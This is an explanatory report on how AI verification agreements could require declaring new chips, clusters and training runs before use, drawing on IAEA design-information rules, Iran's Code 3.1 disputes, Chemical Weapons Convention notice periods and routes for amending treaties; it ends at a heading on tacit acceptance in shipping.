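# Declaring new AI chips and training runs before use: coverage rules in monitoring and verification agreements

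## What would an AI verification agreement cover, and why must things be declared before use?

An AI verification agreement would be a treaty or looser arrangement in which each state accepts duties about AI development on its territory and lets the others check that it keeps them. The model is nuclear arms control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants under agreements of this kind. No agreement in force verifies anyone's use of the computing power behind AI. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

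Most proposed agreements cover computing hardware, or "compute". *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains why. Developers need large amounts of compute to build the most capable models. Inspectors can count this hardware, which occupies buildings and draws power, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave no such traces, and the techniques for looking inside a finished model are too weak to prove anything about it to a rival state.

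An agreement may not cover chips developed after the parties signed it or training methods that nobody foresaw. Several proposals therefore require parties to declare new chips, clusters and training runs before anyone uses them.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor specialised for multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers. A modern AI model is an enormous set of numbers called parameters, and a training run is any computation that sets or changes them. Pre-training sets the parameters from scratch using huge quantities of data. Post-training adjusts an existing model, for example to make it follow instructions. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its parameters. The largest training runs need many thousands of chips at once, so developers connect them with fast network links into clusters housed in data centres.

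FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the total arithmetic in a training run, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the speed of the hardware. Dividing the FLOP by the FLOP/s shows how long the run takes.

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit ones. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and half the peak is a good result for a training run.

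Since many companies make AI chips, analysts convert them all to H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. The usual method, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also follows, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia contains Huawei chips and no Nvidia ones, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory and networking, which also affect training speed, so it only roughly measures how useful the chips are.

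### What a declaration does for an inspector

A declaration is a formal statement, to an inspecting body or to the other parties, about what a party has or plans to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that AI companies and cloud providers declare which large clusters they own and what they run on them. Inspectors would then have to verify that the declarations are correct and complete.

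Checking that declarations are correct is easier than checking that they are complete, because the inspector starts with a location and a claim. The inspector can rerun part of the declared computation and see whether the result matches. They have to look both for false declarations and for truthfully declared runs that break the rules. Checking completeness means looking for undeclared work. If some of it takes place on a declared cluster, the inspector can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done and ask about the gap. If a party has a cluster it never declared, the inspector has to search the country without a location or a claim to start from.

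Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from one that the IAEA uses. They conclude that the regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route on which detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only one time in five, a well-informed violator would hide a cluster, and the regime's detection rate would be one in five.

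Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, follow the chips instead of the declarations. (They write for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group; a GPU is the type of processor to which the H100 belongs.) Their principle is that wherever enough capacity exists to break the agreement, that capacity must be under control. It yields three tasks:

- Keep monitored chips from being misused. This succeeds when no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
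- Bring new chips under monitoring. This succeeds when all new chips above the agreed threshold go into monitored facilities.
- Find hidden chips. This succeeds when no facility above the threshold remains unknown.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states could manage the misuse of monitored chips and the tracking of new ones with means available today, but their confidence rests on drastic measures. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power. If nobody can track new chips, the parties can halt production, since only a handful of firms make the advanced memory, the lithography machines and the chips themselves. Methods that would let permitted work continue under observation are less mature. Baker and colleagues judge that cheats could probably evade monitoring by chips and attached devices until research has advanced considerably. Koopmanschap and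 Barten also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns, any of which might stop a government from cutting the power.

Hidden computing capacity is the weak point of verification. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images, which found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. This is a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But none of those sites was deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a country tries to conceal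 them.

Records of sales and ownership are of limited help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million to an owner, but had located the buildings for only 15%. Public tracking has improved since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the group's tracking covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, by September 2026. The rest is untracked, though much of it surely sits in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners would declare it if a treaty required them to.

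How hard it is to find hidden chips depends on when new chips must be declared. Most existing chips would come under monitoring when each party declares them on joining. If every chip made after that date also comes under monitoring before anyone uses it, inspectors only have to search for a fixed stock of hidden chips that grows older every year. If new chips can be used before they are declared, some can be added to the hidden stock, and inspectors would have to keep searching indefinitely.

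### The MIRI draft and its thresholds

The most fully drafted proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI far smarter than humans as a probable cause of human extinction. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China postpone such systems, possibly for decades. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Post-training above 10^23 FLOP would be illegal, as would any training above 10^24. Further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training, so the lower limit would apply to the many powerful models already in circulation. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents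 would have to be in declared facilities.

Researchers wrote this text, and no government has adopted it. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not exist. Its limits are also very low by current standards. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the size at which the text would ban training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four with a numerical cap on training, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Scher and colleagues argue that their cap needs a wide margin because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

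### How long a cluster takes to cross a threshold

The time a run needs is the threshold divided by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of the peak they achieve. Take 16 H100s working on 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. Together they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, and they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. They need two years for 10^24, which is why Scher and colleagues were willing to leave clusters of that size unmonitored. The same sum for larger clusters gives very different answers:

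| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | 2 minutes | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 14 days |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 9 seconds | 15 minutes | 2.6 hours | 26 hours |

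Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data centre, and the figure for its size is a projection that Epoch AI made in June 2026. The table somewhat overstates what the big sites can do, because it assumes every chip works on one job and ignores the losses that come with scale. Estimates for real sites are still of the same order of magnitude. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to use more than 10^25 FLOP. The Atlanta site could finish a run of that size every 31 hours, while GPT-4's own run took 90 to 100 days.

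A cluster of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could break the MIRI draft's ban in little more than a day. The draft has each party update its register of clusters every 90 days. If the register were the only source of information, a new cluster of this size could finish seven runs of 10^25 FLOP between updates. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the same cluster would need more than three years to break the limit, and a late declaration would do far less harm. The need for declaration before use therefore depends partly on how low the parties set the threshold. It also grows over time, because clusters are getting larger and algorithms are improving. Epoch found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold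 each year, which would press the parties to keep lowering their thresholds.

Speed matters partly because inspectors mostly cannot undo a forbidden training run after discovering it. A training run produces a file, and shutting down the cluster does not remove copies that have already been made. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, an agreement has to police every computer able to run it as well as those able to train it, which is much more intrusive. This argument applies to rules against training itself. An agreement that only required safety tests before public release could accept a declaration made after training, provided that the model was kept secure in the meantime and the parties did not fear its use in secret.

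### Notice, approval and monitoring already in place

"Declared before use" can mean three different duties, and proposals often run them together.

The lightest requirement is notice, meaning that a party tells the others that a run or a new cluster is coming and may then go ahead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would confirm that the notice existed before granting access. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft sketches a gradual path to the full agreement, in which the United States and China notify each other of major training runs well before they accept any limits on them. Notice requires hardly any new technology, but it gives the other side no power to object, and a party that intends to cheat will not send one.

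Requiring approval as well as declaration lets inspectors block a run. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and could not start until American and Chinese inspectors on site had both agreed in writing. But the inspectors approve only the run the developer has described. They would have to check separately that the chips perform that run, and on a large cluster they would have only hours to do so.

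The most demanding duty is therefore to have monitoring working before the chips are switched on. The MIRI draft would require tracking each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, verifying continuously there, and powering off the hardware wherever inspectors could not get enough assurance. Unlike notice or approval, such monitoring does not depend on the developer's honesty about its plans. The tools for this duty are also the least ready. Inspectors and cameras exist, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for verification built into the chips themselves ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

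## How do nuclear and chemical inspectors learn of a new plant before it runs?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention both require states to tell inspectors about a new plant before it operates, and each has its own notice periods. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. These states used to have to declare a new plant six months before the first material arrived, but since 1992 the IAEA has asked for notice as soon as a state decides to build. The nuclear rule has a much richer history because Iran accepted the early deadline, went back on it, and has disputed it with the IAEA for most of the time since 2007.

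### The duty and its date

A state's main commitment to the IAEA is its safeguards agreement, a treaty that follows a common model. Iran's agreement entered into force in 1974. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) applies safeguards to nuclear material, and plants matter because material will pass through them. Article 42 requires Iran to supply design information on a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", but leaves the specific time limits to a second document, the subsidiary arrangements.

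An amendment to the safeguards agreement must go through the same domestic procedures as the original, which in Iran means approval by parliament. Article 39 lets Iran and the IAEA change the subsidiary arrangements by agreement between themselves, which in practice they do by exchanging letters. They can therefore change the date for declaring a new plant without amending the safeguards agreement.

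Design information under Article 43 includes the plant's purpose, capacity and location, the layout of the equipment that uses or produces nuclear material, and the procedures for keeping account of that material. The IAEA uses this information to decide where to measure, where to put cameras and seals, and what records to require. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs, and Iran can keep especially sensitive drawings in the country and have inspectors read them there.

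Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements sets the deadline for submitting design information. The 1976 version for Iran called for it "normally not later than 180 days" before the plant was due to first receive nuclear material. The word "normally" allowed exceptions, and the state controlled the deadline because it decided when the material would arrive.

### Why 180 days was too short

A nuclear plant takes years to build. Six months before the first material arrives, the builders have usually closed the walls and installed most of the pipework, and inspectors can no longer see details that were in plain view earlier. They also need time to plan how to monitor the plant. The old rule did not leave enough of it, according to Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*. (James Acton is a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research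 institute.)

A worse defect was that a state could build an entire plant in secret without breaking the rule. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. Some of its plants were already using undeclared nuclear material. Others, including an enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat, were well advanced but had not yet received any material, and Iraq had no firm obligation to report them. Later that year the IAEA's secretariat told the agency's Board of Governors that it needed much earlier notice.

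The Board endorsed a new timetable in February 1992. The IAEA's model text for subsidiary arrangements, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (IAEA, 1974), has carried it since July of that year, under the name of the modified Code 3.1. It replaces the single deadline with a series:

| Stage | What the state sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Preliminary design information | As soon as the state decides to build or authorises building, whichever comes first |
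| Design and construction | Further design information | As the design develops |
| Before construction | Questionnaire based on the construction plans | At least 180 days before construction starts |
| Before first use | Questionnaire based on the plant as built | At least 180 days before nuclear material arrives |
| Decision to modify an existing plant | Description of any significant change | As soon as the state decides on it |

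The old deadline remains in the row for first use, but by then inspectors should have known about the plant for years. Under the model text, a state must describe its existing plants within 60 days of the safeguards agreement taking effect, and a plant under construction on that date counts as existing. If a state is unsure whether a new location counts as a plant, it must consult the IAEA no later than the decision to build or use nuclear material there. An AI agreement would need similar rules for half-finished data centres and for installations that nobody had thought of as clusters.

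The Board could not impose this timetable. The IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) records that adopting it required amending states' subsidiary arrangements, and that the secretariat had begun consulting governments about the changes. Iran took eleven years to agree. Acton wrote in 2009 that every state without nuclear weapons but with significant nuclear activities had accepted the new rule. The process took up to 17 years but did not require amending any treaty.

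### Checking the plant against the drawings

Design information verification is the IAEA's check that a plant matches its declared design. Inspectors examine the documents and then visit the site to compare the two. They want to make sure that the state does not build in a way of removing material unnoticed, such as a pipe that bypasses a measuring point. (In a data centre, the nearest equivalent might be an undeclared network link that joins two modest clusters into one large one.)

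The visits can begin while the plant is under construction and continue throughout its life. Article 48 of Iran's agreement gives the IAEA the right to send inspectors to verify the design information, and Article 47 provides for that information to be re-examined when operating conditions or safeguards technology change. Early declaration is most useful when inspectors can follow it up with visits, because drawings received on the day of the decision to build show only what the state intends to build, or what it wants others to think it intends.

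### Iran accepts the early deadline and withdraws

Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 by letter on 26 February 2003, shortly after its secret centrifuge plant at Natanz was discovered. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, which most power reactors need at low concentrations and bombs at high ones. On 29 March 2007, five days after the UN Security Council passed another resolution on its nuclear programme, Iran told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the new rule and would go back to the 1976 version, arguing that parliament had not yet ratified the change. The next day, the IAEA asked Iran to reconsider. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), neither side could alter the subsidiary arrangements alone, and the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending them.

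The effects appeared at three sites. At Arak, Iran was building a heavy-water research reactor whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Iran had already supplied design information under its 2003 commitment, but now refused to update it. In April 2007 it also stopped inspectors from verifying what it had supplied, saying the reactor was "far beyond receiving nuclear material". The IAEA had to follow the construction on satellite images. Iran let inspectors back in August 2009 and handed over the updated design in February 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

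Officials publicly announced that Iran had decided to build a power reactor at Darkhovin, but the IAEA received no declaration. Iran sent the agency preliminary information in September 2009, which the agency still described as limited a year later.

Code 3.1 became famous because of an Iranian enrichment plant near Qom, now known as Fordow. On 21 September 2009 Iran disclosed to the IAEA that it was building the plant, its second. President Ahmadinejad called it "perfectly legal". Acton replied within days that Iran should have reported the plant before construction began.

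Whether Iran broke the modified rule depends largely on when it decided to build. The United States said that construction had started before March 2007. If so, Iran broke the rule even by its own account of when the rule applied. Iran said it made the decision in the second half of 2007, after its letter, in which case it broke the rule only if the letter had no effect. The New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that the date is irrelevant because the early deadline bound Iran throughout. The IAEA asked Iran for information about the decision, and by late 2015 it had not received all of it. An inspecting body that ties a deadline to a decision has to be able to date the decision, and a government can conceal a decision more easily than construction.

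After its first visit to the plant at Qom, the IAEA reported in November 2009 that the late disclosure had reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared nuclear plants. The IAEA (2009) Board then passed a resolution urging Iran to suspend construction at Qom and apply the modified Code 3.1. The Board called Iran's conduct "inconsistent with" the subsidiary arrangements but made no formal finding of non-compliance. Iran's envoy warned that the resolution would end Iran's voluntary cooperation, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

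### The Legal Adviser's opinion of March 2009

The Board had a legal reason for caution, which the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) had set out six months before Iran disclosed the plant at Qom. The statement's argument about design information concerned how to classify Iran's refusals over Arak and Darkhovin.

1. The treaty duty is in Articles 8 and 42 of the safeguards agreement, which together require design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new plant.
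2. Iran agreed in February 2003 to the modified Code 3.1, which requires preliminary information at the decision to build.
3. The subsidiary arrangements can change only if both Iran and the IAEA agree. Iran's letter of March 2007 could not restore the old version.
4. Iran withheld updated information on Arak and made no declaration about Darkhovin, a plant it had publicly decided to build. Both omissions were inconsistent with its obligations under the subsidiary arrangements.
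5. Article 42 is broadly worded, however, and for some 22 years before 1992 the IAEA had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it. It is thus "difficult to conclude" that keeping to the old timing in itself breaches the safeguards agreement.

The Legal Adviser supported the last step by counting other states that nothing like the modified code yet covered. More than 60 had operative protocols for small quantities of nuclear material, based on an old standard text, and 27 parties to the NPT had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA could therefore hardly maintain that the NPT system had always required states to give notice when they decided to build.

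Iran presented its refusal to let inspectors into Arak as a consequence of returning to the old version of Code 3.1. The Legal Adviser replied that the code governs when a state sends design information, not when inspectors may check it. The right to check comes from Article 48 of the safeguards agreement and continues throughout a plant's life, whether or not any material has arrived. Blocking the visits was therefore inconsistent with the agreement itself.

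Iran had broken a commitment in each case, but the treaty itself required it to admit inspectors, while a subordinate document required it to report early. The difference may have mattered less in practice than on paper, because neither kind of breach has automatic consequences. Under Article 19, the Board judges whether the IAEA can still verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material. If the Board finds that it cannot, it may report to the Security Council, but it must also give Iran every reasonable chance to provide reassurance.

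### Did the letter of 2003 bind Iran?

Iran based its case on parliament never having ratified the 2003 version. Acton replies that parliament never ratified the original subsidiary arrangements either, so the same argument would void the 1976 version, to which Iran said it was returning. Iran also regularly changes these arrangements without asking parliament. It accepted tighter safeguards at Natanz as the plant grew, and it agreed to unannounced inspections one week before the March 2007 letter. Acton seems clearly right on this point.

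The law professor Daniel Joyner offered a better defence of Iran in *The Qom Enrichment Facility* (2010). He argues that whether an international document is legally binding depends on what the parties intended. Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve treaties, so the safeguards agreement says that it and its amendments take effect only when Iran has met its domestic requirements. The agreement has no such procedure for the subsidiary arrangements, so Joyner infers that Iran never meant them to be law. If he is right, they are agreed guidelines and only Article 42 is binding. Iran would then have declared the Qom plant in time, because in September 2009 the plant had no nuclear material or even centrifuges.

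Andreas Persbo, also an international lawyer, leans toward the view that the subsidiary arrangements are binding. He points out in *Acton vs Joyner* (Persbo, 2010) that the safeguards agreement refers to them throughout, would mean little without them, and provides for them to "enter into force" as a contract does. Article 42 supports his view more than he notices. Joyner quotes the half of the sentence that asks for information as early as possible, but the other half requires the subsidiary arrangements to specify the time limits for new plants. Since the treaty leaves the deadline to be set there, it is hard to see how that deadline could be mere guidance.

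No tribunal has ruled on the question, although Article 22 allows either side to take a dispute to arbitration. Joyner also concedes that the letters between Iran and the IAEA, which might reveal what the parties intended, were not public. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by stating in the main text that deadlines in the technical documents are binding and stay in force until all parties agree to change them.

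In June 2010, Security Council resolution 1929 required Iran to comply with the modified Code 3.1. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, so Joyner's argument did not apply while that requirement was in force. Iran did not comply with the resolution, but it began to apply the early deadline again under the nuclear deal it concluded with six powers in 2015. The resolution's requirements lapsed when the deal took effect in January 2016.

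Iran stopped applying the modified code for the second time on 23 February 2021. The IAEA considers the Security Council resolutions to have been back in force since September 2025, but Iran regards their return as void. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) describes Iran's failure to apply the code as contrary to both the safeguards agreement and the resolutions, a blunter position than the Legal Adviser took in 2009. It adds that Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities under a comprehensive agreement that does not apply the code. The IAEA has received no early design information on the reactors Iran has announced since, and has had to follow the plans through officials' speeches and the website of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

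### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA asked for immediate access to examine the design and verify it on site. Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. On 13 June Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iranian nuclear facilities, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. The United States joined the campaign on 22 June. No evidence links the bombing to the declaration.

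Inspectors have still not seen the plant. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes two further requests in February 2026. Iran answered the first by saying that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". In the second, the IAEA repeated that it was willing to go through the design in Tehran if it could not do so at the site. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again at the end of that month. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, seen by Reuters and covered in Cyprus Mail (2026), the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, where the head of the IAEA has said much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is also stored.

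The IAEA cannot tell whether Iran met the 1976 deadline, because that depends on whether and when nuclear material arrived. If Iran had kept to the modified code, it would have had to report the plant's location and a preliminary design once it decided to build, and inspectors could have visited during construction. The war would still have interrupted their work, but they would have known where to look afterwards. Iran's declaration has so far given them little more than the plant's name.

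### Notice under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets its notice periods in a Verification Annex that is part of the treaty itself. Iran's argument about the status of subsidiary arrangements would therefore not apply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

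Part VI of the annex covers Schedule 1, which contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A state may make small amounts for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack, up to a total of one tonne. It must declare a new facility at least 180 days before operations begin, and give the same notice of planned changes to a declared one. Before the facility starts up, the state must also reach an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections there will work, which comes close to having monitoring in place before use, though only for a handful of small sites.

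The 180 days are counted back from the start of operations, as they were under the old nuclear rule, so a state can lawfully finish much of the construction before it has to tell the OPCW. This matters less than it did in Iraq because the permitted facilities are small. A state that wanted a militarily useful stock would need a much larger plant, which the convention forbids no matter how early the state declares it.

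Part VII of the annex covers Schedule 2, which consists largely of chemical weapons ingredients that industry also uses in moderate quantities. This part requires notice of planned production as well as of plants. A state that expects its plants to exceed the set quantities must declare the coming year's activities at least 60 days before the year begins. If a company later plans additional activity, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts.

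Five days' notice would be too short for most nuclear plants, but Schedule 2 production can begin in an existing factory that the OPCW may already have inspected. A training run on an existing cluster likewise has no construction period during which inspectors might notice it. The five-day rule gives the OPCW no power to refuse. The production is lawful in itself, and inspectors can check the amounts afterwards, because a factory that has made too much of a chemical still has records, stocks and deliveries to account for.

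## By what legal routes can an agreement in force be extended?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's notice periods are in the treaty itself, while the IAEA's are in side documents that states had to accept one by one. An AI agreement would also have to change its rules after governments had joined. International law generally binds states only with their consent. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets common rules for treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

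That exception matters because Article 11 lets states express consent by any means they agree on, and a government can consent, when it joins, to changes that a committee will make later. The routes below differ mainly in when a state consents and how hard it is to refuse.

### Amending the treaty, for everyone or for some

Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all parties must be notified of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it. Each party then decides whether to join, usually by ratification, the formal approval that in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Parties that join apply the amendment among themselves, but the old text still governs their relations with any party that stays out. If an AI agreement were amended this way to cover new processors, a large party that declined the amendment could keep using them undeclared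 without breaching the agreement.

Ratification can take decades. In 1999 the IAEA's members adopted an amendment to enlarge its Board of Governors. Overheid.nl's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, records Canada's ratification in September 2000, Belgium's in January 2022 and Burkina Faso's in September 2024. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted changes to its founding convention in December 2021. They take effect twelve months after two-thirds of its members accept them, and i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* lists them as not yet in force. Seats on a governing body are seldom urgent, so governments frightened by a new kind of chip would presumably move faster, though they would still need their parliaments' approval.

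Article 25 of the Vienna Convention offers a partial remedy by letting states apply an agreement provisionally before it enters into force. Iran provisionally applied its Additional Protocol, a safeguards instrument described below, from January 2016 until February 2021.

Article 41 lets two or more parties change a treaty between themselves alone if the treaty expressly allows it, or if the treaty does not prohibit it and the change does not harm the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. They must normally notify the other parties. Lawyers distinguish this "modification" from amendment, though *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, a chapter of a legal commentary on the convention, warns that the distinction is hard to handle in practice. Few countries make advanced AI chips, so if those countries agreed to sell a new processor only to buyers who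 declared it, the requirement could reach many countries that had never signed the change.

### A new instrument beside the old one

After inspectors found Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's staff sorted their ideas for stronger safeguards by whether the existing agreements allowed them. Mayhew (2023) writes in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that the staff judged they already had the authority to introduce routine environmental sampling and to ask for design information earlier. Other measures needed a new legal basis, including reports from workshops that make centrifuge parts but handle no nuclear material.

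The Board set up a drafting committee in June 1996, and the IAEA records that 61 states attended its first session. The Board approved the text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. That was quick, but the model binds no state until that state concludes its own protocol with the IAEA, and the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that the pace varied widely. Australia signed in September 1997, and its protocol entered into force that December. Armenia signed six days after Australia, but its protocol did not enter into force until June 2004. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, Algeria signed it in 2018, and it was not in force at the end of 2024.

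By June 2025, 144 states had an additional protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A few have joined since, including Guinea and Somalia, whose protocols the EU (2026) welcomed that June.

Some of the states that have not adopted the protocol are small and have not made it a priority, while others object in principle. NTI (2021), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that some states without nuclear weapons regard the older safeguards as sufficient and the protocol as an unnecessary burden. They also object that the nuclear powers press for universal adoption but do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards themselves. Egypt has refused to take on further non-proliferation duties while Israel remains outside the NPT. Hiroshima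 for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making a voluntary instrument the standard, and quotes a draft conference text calling the protocol "the sovereign decision of any State".

A separate instrument is the most flexible of these routes because it can add new kinds of duty. But each state can decide whether to accept the closer scrutiny, and a state with something to hide has the most reason to decline. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023) note in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* that the states without an Additional Protocol include a couple with substantial nuclear industries.

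### Letters between the inspectors and each state

The IAEA used exchanges of letters to spread the modified Code 3.1 without parliamentary approval. From 2005, it used them again in an effort to fix an exemption for states with very little nuclear material.

The exemption is called the small quantities protocol. Its 1974 version suspended most of the safeguards agreement, including the state's first report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to make inspections. The agency therefore could not check that a state qualified for the exemption (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022, *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*). When the IAEA (2005) announced a revision, 76 states had such protocols in force.

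On 20 September 2005 the Board decided that from then on it would approve new protocols only if they followed a revised text. It needed nobody else's agreement for that. For existing protocols, it authorised the IAEA's Director General to exchange letters with each state. By June 2025 most states had switched to the revised text, but 13 still had the 1974 version. Six others, including Saudi Arabia, had given it up in the preceding year. The IAEA now presses the remaining states by declining to draw an annual safeguards conclusion about any state that keeps the old text.

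Under the revised text, the exemption ends when a state's nuclear material passes a set quantity or when the state decides to build a nuclear plant, whichever comes first, according to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). The state must notify the IAEA as soon as it makes that decision. No amendment is needed at that point, because the state has already agreed to the consequence. An AI agreement could excuse countries with few chips from most duties on the same terms, and the full rules would apply from the day a government authorises a covered cluster.

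### Lists that a governing body can change

The Additional Protocol has two technical annexes. Annex I names 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, whose scale a state must report, and Annex II lists equipment whose export it must report. The drafters expected both to go out of date, and Article 16(b) lets the Board amend them on the advice of a working group of experts that any IAEA member may join. An amendment takes effect in every state's protocol four months after the Board adopts it, with no ratification.

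By 2023 nobody had used the IAEA Additional Protocol's procedure for updating its annexes, though on paper it is close to ideal for a fast-moving technology. In *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (2023), Goodman of the US State Department and Stern of Brookhaven National Laboratory trace how Annex II and the list it was based on have diverged. Annex II copied the Trigger List, an export-control list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. The suppliers have kept revising their list, while Annex II still has the wording of the 1990s. Sevini and colleagues count ten additions to the Trigger List since 1997, including neutron detectors and special valves for enrichment plants.

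Mayhew, who works at a research centre in Vienna, describes the practical effects of this. Annex II covers equipment for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, but its drafters had one chemical process in mind and left out the electrorefiners that some newer methods use. Its entry on coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has since changed, so an exporter could fail to report a modern pump or report one needlessly. Graphite pure enough for reactors is now so easy to obtain that experts might remove it from the list.

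Perhaps the main reason for the failure to act is that member states and the IAEA's staff would each prefer the other to go first. The experts' group would also be expected to work by consensus, as the Board's own committees do, which gives a determined minority a good chance of blocking it. In the one serious attempt, in 2006, the staff proposed a review to a committee that the Board had created to strengthen safeguards, but the committee could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew blames the committee's political origins and warns that if a power goes unused for long enough, using it becomes a political act. Some governments also fear having to rewrite domestic laws that refer to the annexes.

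The simplified procedure may even have weakened the first lists. During the negotiations, delegations disagreed over whether to include the recovery of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of some nuclear weapons. The chairman proposed adopting only the items everyone accepted, since the rest could be added later through the simplified procedure, but tritium was never added. Drafters of an AI agreement would be tempted to postpone decisions on disputed chips in the same way.

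### Tacit acceptance in shipping
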